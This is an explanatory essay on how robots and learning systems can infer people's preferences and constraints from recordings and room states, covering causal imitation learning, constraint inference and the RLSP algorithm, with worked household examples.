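Researchers represent such cases with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Suppose a parent leaves the hall light off whenever the baby is asleep, and the camera can see the hall. Let $U$ be whether the baby is asleep, $S$ the hall light, $X$ lifting the kettle early and $Y$ how well the morning goes for the parent:

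$$S \leftarrow U \rightarrow X \qquad\qquad U \rightarrow Y \leftarrow X$$

The recording contains only $S$ and $X$. A learner would find that early lifting goes with a dark hall, so it would lift the kettle early on the day the bulb blows. Researchers call the sleeping baby an unobserved confounder because it affects both the action and the outcome but is not in the recording.

The diagram also separates watching from acting. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a farm where the season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs. Noticing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes gives the farmer a clue to the season, but setting it to ten minutes herself does not. Similarly, when a parent lifts the kettle early, that is evidence that the baby is asleep, but a robot that lifts it early equally often may do so on mornings when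 the baby is awake.

### When copying can succeed

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when a learner can do as well as the demonstrator despite hidden context. In its main example, a drone filming a motorway records the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see.

In a toy version, the traffic and the light each take one of two values, and the light is as likely to match the traffic as to differ from it. The driver should speed up when they match and hold back when they differ. A driver who sees both always earns a reward of 1. In the footage, the driver speeds up half the time regardless of the traffic, so a learner that copies these frequencies perfectly acts at random and averages 0.5. More footage wouldn't help, because the learner already matches the footage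 exactly.

Copying does work if the learner sees everything that directly influenced the action, and no hidden factor affects both the action and something else in the diagram. Zhang and colleagues also prove a more general condition. Take the diagram and erase the arrows that leave the action $X$. Any connection that remains between $X$ and the outcome $Y$ runs through something other than the action's own effect, such as a shared cause. The diagram guarantees that a learner can match the demonstrator's results if, and only if, some set $Z$ of facts available to the learner blocks every remaining connection:

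$$Y \perp X \mid Z$$

The learner then copies how often the demonstrator took each action given $Z$. In the kitchen, the connection $X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$ remains, because the hall light is only a symptom of $U$ and does not block the path. A hidden factor that affects the action but not the outcome does no harm. Someone may choose a blue or a green mug according to mood, and a robot that picks the two colours in the same proportions will make equally good tea.

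Extra information can make the copy worse, as the dashboard light did. In a test based on the motorway recordings, the footage also showed a car on the left braking, and hidden weather affected both that braking and the driver's reward. A learner that used only the front car's speed matched the distribution of the driver's rewards almost exactly, at a distance of 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match. A learner that also used the left car's braking was 0.29 away.

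Copying is sometimes possible even when no blocking set exists. If the recording shows an intermediate result that carries all the action's influence on the outcome, the learner may be able to make that result happen as often as it did for the demonstrator. The learner would then match the demonstrator's average success, though not necessarily on the same occasions.

None of this reveals the driver's objective. Even unlimited recordings don't determine how well a given policy would do, because they don't show the reward. The only guarantee is that the copy will do as well as the driver by whatever standard the driver had. That guarantee also requires the right diagram, and someone who doesn't know about the baby will leave the baby out of it.

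As with the dashboard light, more footage from the same setting may not reveal the error. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated an ant-like robot finding its way through a maze in a wind that was not recorded in the data. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, while the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. During training, ordinary imitation methods did about as well as versions that ignored the compass. When the wind changed, all four ordinary methods failed on every attempt in both of the ant's mazes. In the larger maze, the best version without the compass succeeded 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the expert. A simulated humanoid was harder to train, and in its medium maze the best such version succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the expert. The researchers knew which sensor to leave out because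 they had built the simulation.

### What the demonstrator knew and what nobody knew

Some hidden facts are known to the demonstrator, like the sleeping baby. Others are hidden from everyone, like a fault that makes the kettle switch off at a slightly different temperature each day. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat the two separately, using the example of airline tickets. Pricing experts know about holidays and events that the data leave out. Operating costs also move the final price, but the experts don't know them when they set the profit margin. The recorded action is

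$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^{\varepsilon}_t$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert knows, and $u^{\varepsilon}_t$ is the noise that nobody knows.

Earlier records help with both. A run of high prices suggests a holiday season, so the learner can partly infer $u^o_t$ from the past. The noise is harder to handle, because a cost shock affects both the recent situation and the current price, and a learner that simply copies the expert will mistake that effect for the expert's reasoning. The method therefore assumes that a shock lasts fewer than $k$ steps, so records at least $k$ steps old cannot contain the current shock. It uses only those records to predict the current situation and action, and fits the policy to the predictions. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.

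Shao and colleagues trained each method on 40 recordings of 500 steps, for ticket pricing and for simulated robots that had to move at a target speed known only to the expert. On the ticket task, plain copying did about as badly as acting at random, with or without the history. A rival method that removed the noise but ignored the season did better, and the new method did best. Its lead nearly disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because records that old contained little information about the current season.

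The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and that someone knows $k$ or an upper limit on it, which the data generally cannot confirm. Shao and colleagues warn against using it in healthcare, where hidden factors typically act in more complicated ways. The method also needs a long record. In a kitchen, the useful history might be the parent tiptoeing past the baby's door, which a clip trimmed to hand movements would leave out.

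### What the person could choose, and what they noticed

In economics, the theory of revealed preference holds that someone who picks one thing when another is available prefers the first. A learner who can't see which options were available can therefore misread a choice. Suppose a person makes cheap tea on ten mornings. If the learner assumes that the expensive tea was also an option, the same arithmetic as for the kettle would make the learner almost certain that the person likes the cheap tea. But if the person couldn't afford the expensive tea, they would have used the cheap tea whether they liked it or not, so the ten mornings should not have changed the learner's belief.

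The available options can also change what a choice means. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes Sen's example of a guest who leaves the last apple on the table but might well have taken one had there been two. This looks inconsistent to an observer who only compares "apple" with "no apple", but it makes sense if the guest likes apples and thinks it rude to take the last one. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses.

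Suppose a camera records someone making drinks in a shared kitchen but cannot see into the tea box. The person always has tea, except on the 30 mornings in 100 when only one bag is left. On those mornings they have coffee and leave the last bag for someone else. A learner that sees only the drinks, and models the choices as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, would infer that the reward for tea is only 0.85 higher than the reward for coffee. It would not learn that the person was being courteous.

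People also overlook things, so standard choice data mix up what people value with what they perceive (Caplin 2016, *Measuring and Modeling Attention*). *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay 2012) examines what an observer can learn when someone picks the best option they notice. Without any restriction on attention, the observer learns nothing about what the person prefers, because the person might have noticed only what they took. The paper therefore assumes that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what the person notices.

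In one of their examples, with drinks in place of letters, a woman's choices depend on what is in the cupboard, and two different rankings explain all of them.

| In the cupboard | She picks | Noticed, if she ranks green, black, coffee | Noticed, if she ranks black, coffee, green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black tea, coffee, green tea | Black tea | Black tea, coffee | All three |
| Black tea, coffee | Black tea | Both | Both |
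| Coffee, green tea | Coffee | Coffee only | Both |
| Black tea, green tea | Green tea | Both | Green tea only |

Green tea may be her favourite or her least favourite, but both rankings put black tea above coffee. She switches from black tea to green when coffee is no longer available, so she must have noticed the coffee when she picked black tea over it.

The method relies on inconsistent choices. If the woman had always chosen in line with a single ranking, nobody could tell from her choices whether she had compared the drinks or noticed only the one she took. The same is true of a person who takes the same mug from the same shelf every morning. An observer also needs to know what was in the cupboard each time, but a video often shows only what the person took.

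### Demonstrators who are wrong

When a person acts on a false belief, the learner has to infer the belief along with the preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people walking to lunch on a small street map. Its model describes a person by what they like, what they believe about which places are open, how strongly they discount later rewards, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how random their choices are. It infers all of these together using Bayes' rule, which Baker and colleagues applied only to goals.

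In one case, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a closed noodle shop. They may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed, avoided a doughnut shop on the shorter route because they knew they would give in, or walked more or less at random. The model allows for all three explanations. It infers that the person probably likes noodles a lot if they believed the noodle shop was open, and that otherwise the walk is no evidence of how much they like noodles.

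When 40 people wrote their own explanations of this walk, the three most common kinds matched the model's. In another test, the person ate at the doughnut shop on two days and at the café on one. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. A slim majority of 50 people agreed (54%, with a margin of error of seven points).

The model had a complete map that included the closed shop, and it allowed for only the mistakes written into it. It started with every value within set limits equally likely. Evans and colleagues judged its inferences by comparing them with people's, because the walks to lunch were hypothetical.

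A demonstrator's uncertainty can sometimes help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions made without full information and shows that preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain. Suppose a parent lifts the kettle early when they think there is a 20% chance that the baby is asleep, but not when they think the chance is 10%. If they are weighing the two possible mistakes, they must consider waking the baby between four and nine times as bad as having cooler tea for no reason. If the parent always knew whether the baby was asleep, their choices would reveal only that both mistakes are bad. To calculate the range, the learner must know what the parent thought the chances were.

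### Which hidden factors average out

Collecting more video averages out the effects of hidden factors that vary and push choices in both directions. For example, some people wrongly think the near mug is dirty and others wrongly think the far one is, so these mistakes should roughly cancel across a thousand homes.

A sleeping baby gives parents a reason to lift the kettle early, never late. Suppose 200 homes in 1,000 have one, and those parents always lift the kettle early, while everyone else does so half the time. Early lifts then make up 60% of the total. With β = 1, the learner infers a typical preference of about 0.4 for water below boiling, though nobody in the example has this preference. Filming 10,000 homes would only reduce the uncertainty around the same wrong estimate. Shao and colleagues' equation has this limitation too. It assumes that the noise averages zero, so it treats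 any other average as part of the expert's policy. If unseen costs add £20 to the typical ticket, the learner will infer that the experts wanted to charge £20 more.

| Hidden factor | More mornings in one home | Many homes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about which mug is dirty | Cancel if the mistakes vary | Cancel |
| A baby who sleeps late every day | Stays | Shrinks, but remains |
| A landlord's ban on gas rings | Stays | Shrinks if the landlords differ |
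| A city-wide notice to boil tap water | Stays while the notice lasts | Stays if all the homes are in the city |

The boil-water notice is the hardest to detect because everyone filmed does the same thing, as with taking off shoes at the door. The footage would suggest that the city's residents like the taste of boiled water. Footage from the next city would help, but somebody has to know about the notice to label it usefully.

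## Can limits be inferred from what people never do?

While a city is under notice to boil its tap water, footage from a thousand kitchens would show nobody filling a glass straight from the tap. A learner could infer from this that something was stopping people. Researchers call this constraint inference. It works best when the learner already knows what a person wants. For example, if someone heading for the kettle keeps walking round a rug when crossing it would be shorter, something probably rules out crossing it.

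### Ten trips round a rug

Suppose four equally good routes lead from the door to the kettle, and one crosses a rug. Someone with no preference among the routes would stay off the rug on any one trip with probability 0.75, and on ten trips in a row with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. Someone who follows a rule against crossing the rug would stay off it every time. After seeing ten trips that all avoid the rug, a learner that initially gave such a rule a 50% probability would be 95% sure of it, and one that started at 5% would reach 48%.

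Now suppose the rug lies so far out of the way that a person without a rule would cross it on only one trip in a hundred. The probability that such a person makes ten trips without crossing it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Ten trips without a crossing therefore raise the probability of a rule only from 50% to 53%. About 286 such trips would provide as much evidence as the ten trips did in the first case.

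Avoiding a shortcut is much stronger evidence of a limit. If crossing the rug saves two steps and each step lowers reward by 1, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 crosses it 88% of the time and has only a 0.002 probability of avoiding it on three trips in a row. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy floor also suggests that people have been walking around it. In each case, the learner has to estimate how often people would otherwise have gone that way, which depends on what they want.

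### Choosing the rule that explains the most

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The learner starts with a model of the place without any hidden constraints, and with a reward function such as "reach the goal by the shortest path". It then does the following:

1. It predicts how often a person would take each route, using the Boltzmann rule.
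2. It lists possible constraints, each of which forbids a single location, a single kind of movement or a single feature, such as stepping on anything blue.
3. It removes any constraint that a recorded trip breaks.
4. For each remaining constraint, it adds up the predicted probability of all the routes that the constraint would forbid.
5. It adopts the constraint with the largest total, updates its predictions and starts again, until another constraint would improve the fit too little.

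Step 4 is the rug calculation in a more general form. Forbidding some routes makes every permitted route more probable. If the forbidden routes had a total probability of $p$, the probability of $N$ recorded trips rises by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{trips} \mid \text{constraint})}{P(\text{trips} \mid \text{no constraint})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^N$$

For ten trips and $p = 0.25$ the factor is about 18, and for $p = 0.01$ it is 1.1.

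The learner needs the stopping rule because the best-fitting explanation of any recording is a ban on everything the person did not do. Without the rule, it would infer that someone who never danced on camera was forbidden to dance. Scobee and Sastry stop when the improvement per trip, ln(1/(1 − p)), falls to 0.1 or less, so a constraint has to forbid at least 9.5% of the behaviour that the model currently predicts. This threshold does not depend on the number of trips, so after one trip along one of the four routes, the algorithm would forbid the other three in turn, while a thousand trips that avoided the out-of-the-way rug would not lead it to add a constraint. In their experiments, however, more demonstrations reduced the share of false constraints.

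The first test of the algorithm used 100 simulated trips across a 9-by-9 grid. The algorithm found several hidden constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so few trips would have included that move even without the ban.

They then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. To avoid guessing what the walkers wanted, they estimated the reward function from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle. It also marked three squares that were not part of the obstacle. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the marked ones already made people unlikely to reach them.

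### Cheaper paths that nobody took

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives a stricter argument. If a person takes the best path that respects every constraint, then any better path must break one. The algorithm is given the measure used to rank paths, the person's required start and end points, and how they can move. It generates many better paths that fit this information and infers that each must pass through at least one unsafe place.

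To find those places, Chou and colleagues divide the floor into cells and have a program label each one safe or unsafe. Suppose a person walks through cells 1, 4, 5 and 3, though an easier path runs through cells 1, 2 and 3. Cells 1 and 3 are safe because the person used them, so cell 2 must be unsafe. If the easier path also crossed cell 6, the program could infer only that at least one of cells 2 and 6 is unsafe. If somebody walked through cell 6 on a different errand, the program could infer that cell 2 is the unsafe one, because the method combines demonstrations of different tasks.

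If the route across the rug were one of four equally good routes, this method would reveal nothing about the rug. The method also has to allow for people who don't take the best path. If their walks can be up to 10% longer than necessary, an 11-metre walk shows only that something blocks every path shorter than 10 metres.

### Larger problems and rules with exceptions

Checking locations one by one is impractical for a robot whose state consists of 113 continuously varying numbers. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) instead train a neural network to rate how permissible each action is in each state. They alternate between two stages. First, a simulated robot learns to collect as much reward as it can while avoiding actions with low ratings. They then adjust the network to raise its ratings for what the demonstrator did and lower them for what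 the robot did, with a penalty for forbidding more than necessary.

In their tests, simulated robots learned to stay out of a forbidden area about as well as the demonstrators did. A rival method, adapted from imitation learning, did equally well. But when the researchers transferred the constraints learned from a four-legged robot to a simpler robot and to one with two disabled legs, only their method still matched the demonstrators. Robots using the rival method's constraint never entered the forbidden area, but they collected less reward than robots that ignored the constraint, which suggests that it ruled out too much. A learner can therefore behave well on the original task even when it has inferred the wrong constraint.

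In another test, a robot earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile. The demonstrators drove laps of a track, while a robot trained only on the points went back and forth over one tile. Anwar and colleagues' method learned to avoid this behavior, but the underlying problem was that the points did not represent what the designers wanted. When people pass up actions that the given reward favors, the method infers that those actions are forbidden. A learner that assumed everyone wants their tea as quickly as possible might watch someone who enjoys making tea slowly and infer that hurrying is forbidden.

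The algorithms so far handle exceptions poorly. If someone dashes across the rug once in 200 trips to answer the phone, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards the rule, even though about 50 crossings would be expected if there were no rule. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, allow for exceptions with a soft constraint, which only has to hold on average:

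$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

Here $c$ is the cost of each step and $d$ is the limit on the average total cost per trip. If crossing the rug costs 1, everything else costs 0 and there is no discounting, then $d = 0.01$ permits an average of one crossing per hundred trips.

Their learner finds the policy that collects the most reward under its current estimate of $c$. It then raises the cost of the policies it has found so far, while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the limit, and repeats. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the demonstrator's if no other policy earns the same reward. This guarantee covers the behaviour but not the constraint itself, because different constraints could lead to the same behaviour. The practical version does not have the guarantee, although it converged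 in their experiments.

### What the benchmark found

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. The first trains a classifier to separate the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the second adds penalties to the reward, as in adversarial imitation learning. The third extends Scobee and Sastry's maximum-entropy approach to continuous movement. The fourth, introduced in the paper, estimates a range of possible constraints instead of a single one. The table shows how often the trained agents broke the true constraint in 100 test runs.

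| Task | Classifier | Adversarial | Maximum entropy | Range of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah robot | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walking robot | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimming robot | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway speed limit | 33% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway distance to other cars | 33% | 19% | 41% | 31% |

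No method was consistently best. The adversarial method often had the lowest figure, but partly because its agents accomplished less. On the speed-limit task, its agents earned a reward of −19.3 before any violation, compared with −0.9 for the new method.

Liu and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the constraint. The learners' violations rose sharply as that share increased. The maximum-entropy method held up best, but even it did much worse at 80%. This is a serious weakness, because footage of ordinary people surely contains some rule-breaking.

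The highway tasks used recorded human traffic, but the demonstrators were software agents that the researchers trained to stay below 40 metres a second or at least 20 metres from other cars. Liu and colleagues explain that they could not use real drivers because nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers follow. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can recover a limit that researchers imposed on a program, which is easier to check than a limit that people set for themselves.

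### When nobody supplies the goal

All of these methods rely on a reward function that the researchers supply or estimate separately. Gaurav and colleagues explain that without one, it is difficult to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Chou and colleagues give a similar reason for assuming that the cost of each path is known.

Suppose crossing the rug, one of the four routes, carries a penalty of 3. With β = 1, the person crosses it on 1.6% of trips and divides the rest equally among the other three routes. Now suppose the rug carries no penalty, but each of the other routes passes a sunny window, which is worth 3 to this person. They still cross the rug on 1.6% of trips, because the Boltzmann rule depends only on differences in reward. More footage of the same trips therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters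 when the person or a robot carries laundry to another room and no route has a window, because the rug should then be avoided only if it carries a penalty.

With raw video, the learner has to guess the goal from the same footage it uses to look for constraints. Reasons outside the frame, such as a sleeping baby, can distort that guess. Scobee and Sastry's recordings of the empty floor are one way to avoid this problem, provided that only the obstacle changed. To do the same for the rug, a learner would need footage from before somebody laid it.

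Some earlier methods need examples of unsafe behaviour, which are dangerous to collect. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) describes a system that uses only demonstrations that respect the constraints. The system learns from these to predict how a robot's actions change its state. It then makes random changes to the demonstrator's actions and uses the predictions to estimate what would have happened. If a changed sequence would have earned more reward, the system treats it as a probable violation, since a perfect demonstrator would otherwise have done it. This is Chou and colleagues' argument about better paths, except that the system learns how the robot moves instead of being given a model of its motion.

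In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas that the system inferred had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. The average was 0.43 for the main rival, which also received data that could include violations. The researchers also tested the system on five simulated walking and running tasks. The table shows the average number of steps that broke the constraint in runs of up to 1,000 steps. In the last column, a neural network's estimate replaced the true reward.

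| Task and constraint | Rival, true reward | New method, true reward | New method, estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

The results varied a lot between runs, but violations rose on every task when the method used an estimated reward instead of the true one, and on two tasks it then did worse than the rival method. Even the estimate came from a network trained on the true reward's values. Zhang and colleagues reduced the violations by also training the network to match how the true reward changes with each state and action, which requires still more knowledge of the reward.

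### Demonstrators who cannot see the whole room

A person's lack of knowledge can also lead a learner to infer constraints that don't exist. If a guest takes the long way round because a curtain hides a door, the learner might infer that the door is forbidden or blocked.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, model a demonstrator who can see in every direction but not through obstacles. The demonstrator plans the shortest path given the obstacles seen so far, and plans again when another comes into view. They may therefore walk into a dead end and turn back, which would be a poor choice for someone with a map.

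Many arrangements of obstacles can explain the same walk, so the learner does not pick one. To judge a new path, it looks for an arrangement that fits the walk and leaves the new path clear. The path is possibly safe if the learner finds one, and certainly unsafe if it can show that none exists. The exhaustive search can take too long, so in their experiments Knuth and colleagues use a faster search that may miss some arrangements. The learner also has to be told at which points the demonstrator gathered new information, and a shelf camera may not show where a guest was looking.

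### Four reasons for never doing something

Even when a learner can tell that a person's avoidance is not chance, there are at least four possible reasons for it.

| Reason | Why someone never crosses the rug | What might make them cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The owner has asked people to keep off | The owner withdraws the request |
| Disliked | They hate the feel of it under bare feet | They are in a hurry |
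| Impossible | Their wheelchair catches on its edge | Somebody tapes the edge down |
| Never thought of | A sofa used to block the way, and they haven't reconsidered since somebody removed it | A visitor points out the shortcut |

Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers both what is forbidden and what is impossible. Their examples for a car are a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour and an engine too weak to accelerate beyond a certain rate. If a learning algorithm is given what a person or machine can physically do, as Chou and colleagues assume, it can rule out some impossible actions beforehand. But the volunteers' tracks would have looked much the same whether they were walking round a heavy box or a square of tape they had been asked not to cross.

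The methods also tend to report a dislike as a constraint if the supplied reward leaves it out. Observing the person when more is at stake could distinguish the two. Suppose someone's dislike of crossing a rug amounts to a penalty of 5, and crossing it normally saves them time worth 2. With β = 1, they walk round it 95% of the time. If the phone rings and the time saved is worth 8, they cross it 95% of the time, while someone strictly following a rule against crossing still walks round. After seeing a crossing, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would drop the constraint without learning that the person dislikes the rug. A soft constraint allows occasional crossings, but a limit on their average number can produce the same behaviour as a penalty for each one.

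Only Knuth and colleagues' method addresses ignorance, and it covers things the demonstrator has not seen, not things they have seen but never considered. The person who remembers the sofa can see that it has gone, and the woman may not have noticed the green tea in her cupboard. In both cases, the recording doesn't show which options the person considered.

A robot that treats all four reasons as a ban will respect the owner's request. But it will also detour around the rug in the wheelchair user's home, even if its own wheels could cross it easily, and it will keep avoiding the spot where a sofa stood before it was removed years ago.

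## What does the state of a room reveal about the people who live there?

Constraint inference starts from a record of how people move. A household robot in a new home has no such record, but it can look around. If a vase stands on the floor between the door and the table, and people have crossed the room every day for months, they have probably taken care not to knock it over. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) build on this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, arguing that people arrange the places they use to suit themselves, so the state of a room is evidence of what its occupants want even if nobody has filmed them.

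"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" addresses incomplete instructions. In its main example, a woman called Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. If the robot earns reward only for being at the door, it will go straight through the vase. It can predict that the vase will break, but its reward function doesn't penalize that. Alice's omission is understandable, because people seldom think to ask for things they already have.

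Some features of a room are better evidence than others of what its occupants want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) compares an intact vase with a dusty one. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, which Alice, who lives in the room, would be unlikely to make if she didn't care about it. Dust settles on the vase whatever she wants, so it is hardly evidence of her preferences. A robot can tell the difference only if it has a model of how the room changes on its own, and without one it might conclude that Alice likes dust.

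### Adding up the possible histories

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that Alice spent $T$ steps in the room before the robot arrived, and that she was Boltzmann-rational. Her reward for each state is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ stands for the weights. The robot sees only $s_0$, the state of the room when it arrives. Many histories could have ended in that state, so its probability is the sum of theirs:

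$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{h} p(h \mid \theta)$$

Here $h$ is any sequence of states and actions that ends in $s_0$. RLSP searches for the θ that maximizes this sum, with a prior that favours weights near zero.

Suppose Alice has had three chances to pick an apple, and the robot finds two apples in a basket that started out empty. She could have rested on the first, second or third occasion, so three histories fit. If an apple is worth θ to her and β = 1, she picks one with probability $p = e^\theta/(1 + e^\theta)$ each time, and the three histories together have probability $3p^2(1-p)$. This probability is 0.38 if θ is 0, 0.44 if θ is 0.69 and 0.28 if θ is 2. It is highest when θ is 0.69, so the robot infers that Alice likes collecting apples.

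RLSP reaches the best estimate in small steps. This formula gives the direction of each step:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{h} p(h \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(h \mid \theta)$$

The last term is the change in θ that would make one particular history more probable. The algorithm averages these changes over all the histories, giving more weight to histories that are more probable given the state of the room and the current θ. In the apple example, the change for each history is the number of apples Alice picked minus the number that the current θ predicts. When θ is 0, the prediction is 1.5, so each of the three histories contributes 0.5 and θ goes up. θ stops rising when the prediction reaches 2.

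A real room has far more possible histories. Someone with five possible actions at each step could carry out about 95 trillion different sequences of 20 actions. RLSP avoids listing these sequences by working through the steps in order and keeping running totals for each state. This works only if the room has few enough states to list. The researchers also have to supply the features and a model of how each action changes the room.

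The robot then has two sets of weights, one inferred from the room and one that Alice has stated. Shah and colleagues simply add them:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

A larger λ makes the robot follow the instruction more closely. The inferred weights are useful mainly as a correction to the instruction, because on their own they would usually lead the robot to leave everything as it is.

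### Five tests in small grid worlds

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three simpler rules. The first follows the stated reward and ignores everything else. The second also penalises any departure from the features of the room as the robot found it. The third uses relative reachability, a penalty that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define as

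$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing, and $S$ is the set of all states. $R(s; x)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $s$ to $x$. In the version that Shah and colleagues used, it is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it cannot, assuming a world without chance events. Suppose a room has ten possible states, five of which include an intact vase. Breaking the vase makes those five unreachable, so the penalty is 5/10, or 0.5. Moving a chair carries no penalty because the robot can move it back.

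The table shows which rules led to the right behaviour, with λ tuned for each rule. "Partly" means the rule worked only with a small penalty.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalise any deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collecting apples | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, full instruction | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
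| Batteries, partial instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first test, RLSP inferred that Alice disliked broken vases, and the robot went around the vase. RLSP also gave carpets a small positive weight, because most of Alice's possible routes crossed one. This was another accidental detail, though harmless in this test.

The second test added a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The rule against any deviation made the robot break the train immediately, because a running train keeps changing its position. RLSP put no weight on the train's position because it could be explained without Alice's preferences.

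In the third test, the stated reward was zero. The basket had been empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and its robot went on picking them. Neither penalty can produce this behaviour, because a penalty only discourages a robot from acting.

A version of the room with batteries tests whether a robot can recognise a welcome side effect. The train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery, and the batteries can't be replaced. There were two when Alice started and one when the robot arrived. The full instruction rewards both keeping the train running and being at the purple door, while the partial one mentions only the door. Relative reachability penalises the robot for using up the last battery, so under the partial instruction it let the train stop. Krakovna and colleagues allow for necessary damage,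 such as breaking eggs for an omelette, by making the task's reward large enough to outweigh the penalty, but that doesn't help when the instruction leaves out the reason for the damage, which here is to keep the train running.

The RLSP robot delivered the battery, but it had inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries. Shah and colleagues note that the state of the room barely distinguishes between these preferences. Using the battery satisfied both, so the test could not show that the second was wrong. In a house with no train and a drawer full of spare batteries, the same weights would give the robot a reason to throw the batteries away.

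These tests show what each rule can do in principle, since Shah and colleagues designed the five worlds to display their algorithm's properties and chose the features in advance. In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues predict that RLSP would interfere in places that change on their own, because it treats the state the robot finds as the standard. They give the example of a restaurant where a robot with a poorly designed penalty takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. The train test is some evidence against the prediction, since RLSP left the moving train alone. But the train keeps coming back to the same place, so the test doesn't cover permanent changes such as a customer eating sushi.

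### How the room began, and how long ago

RLSP failed only the far-away vase test. Alice started in a corner and her shortest route went nowhere near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. RLSP correctly gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot, whose own route passed the vase, broke it.

Shah and colleagues repeated the tests without giving RLSP Alice's starting position. RLSP had to treat every starting state as equally likely, including ones from which her shortest route would have gone through the vase. The intact vase then counted as evidence that she had avoided it, so the robot avoided it too. This is the right behaviour, but the room contained no more evidence than before. RLSP gave weight to walks that Alice never took, and the robot would have avoided the vase in the same way if she had disliked it.

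Not knowing the starting state also weakens good evidence. In the apple example, suppose the basket was equally likely to have started empty or with one apple in it. If it started empty, Alice picked two apples out of a possible three, and if not, she picked one. When θ is 0, the three histories that start with an empty basket each contribute 0.5 and the three that start with one apple each contribute −0.5, so they cancel and the best estimate falls from 0.69 to 0. In the real tests, the estimates for apples and for the vase in the first room also shrank, but the robot still behaved correctly. The spurious weight on carpets nearly disappeared because many of the additional routes didn't cross one.

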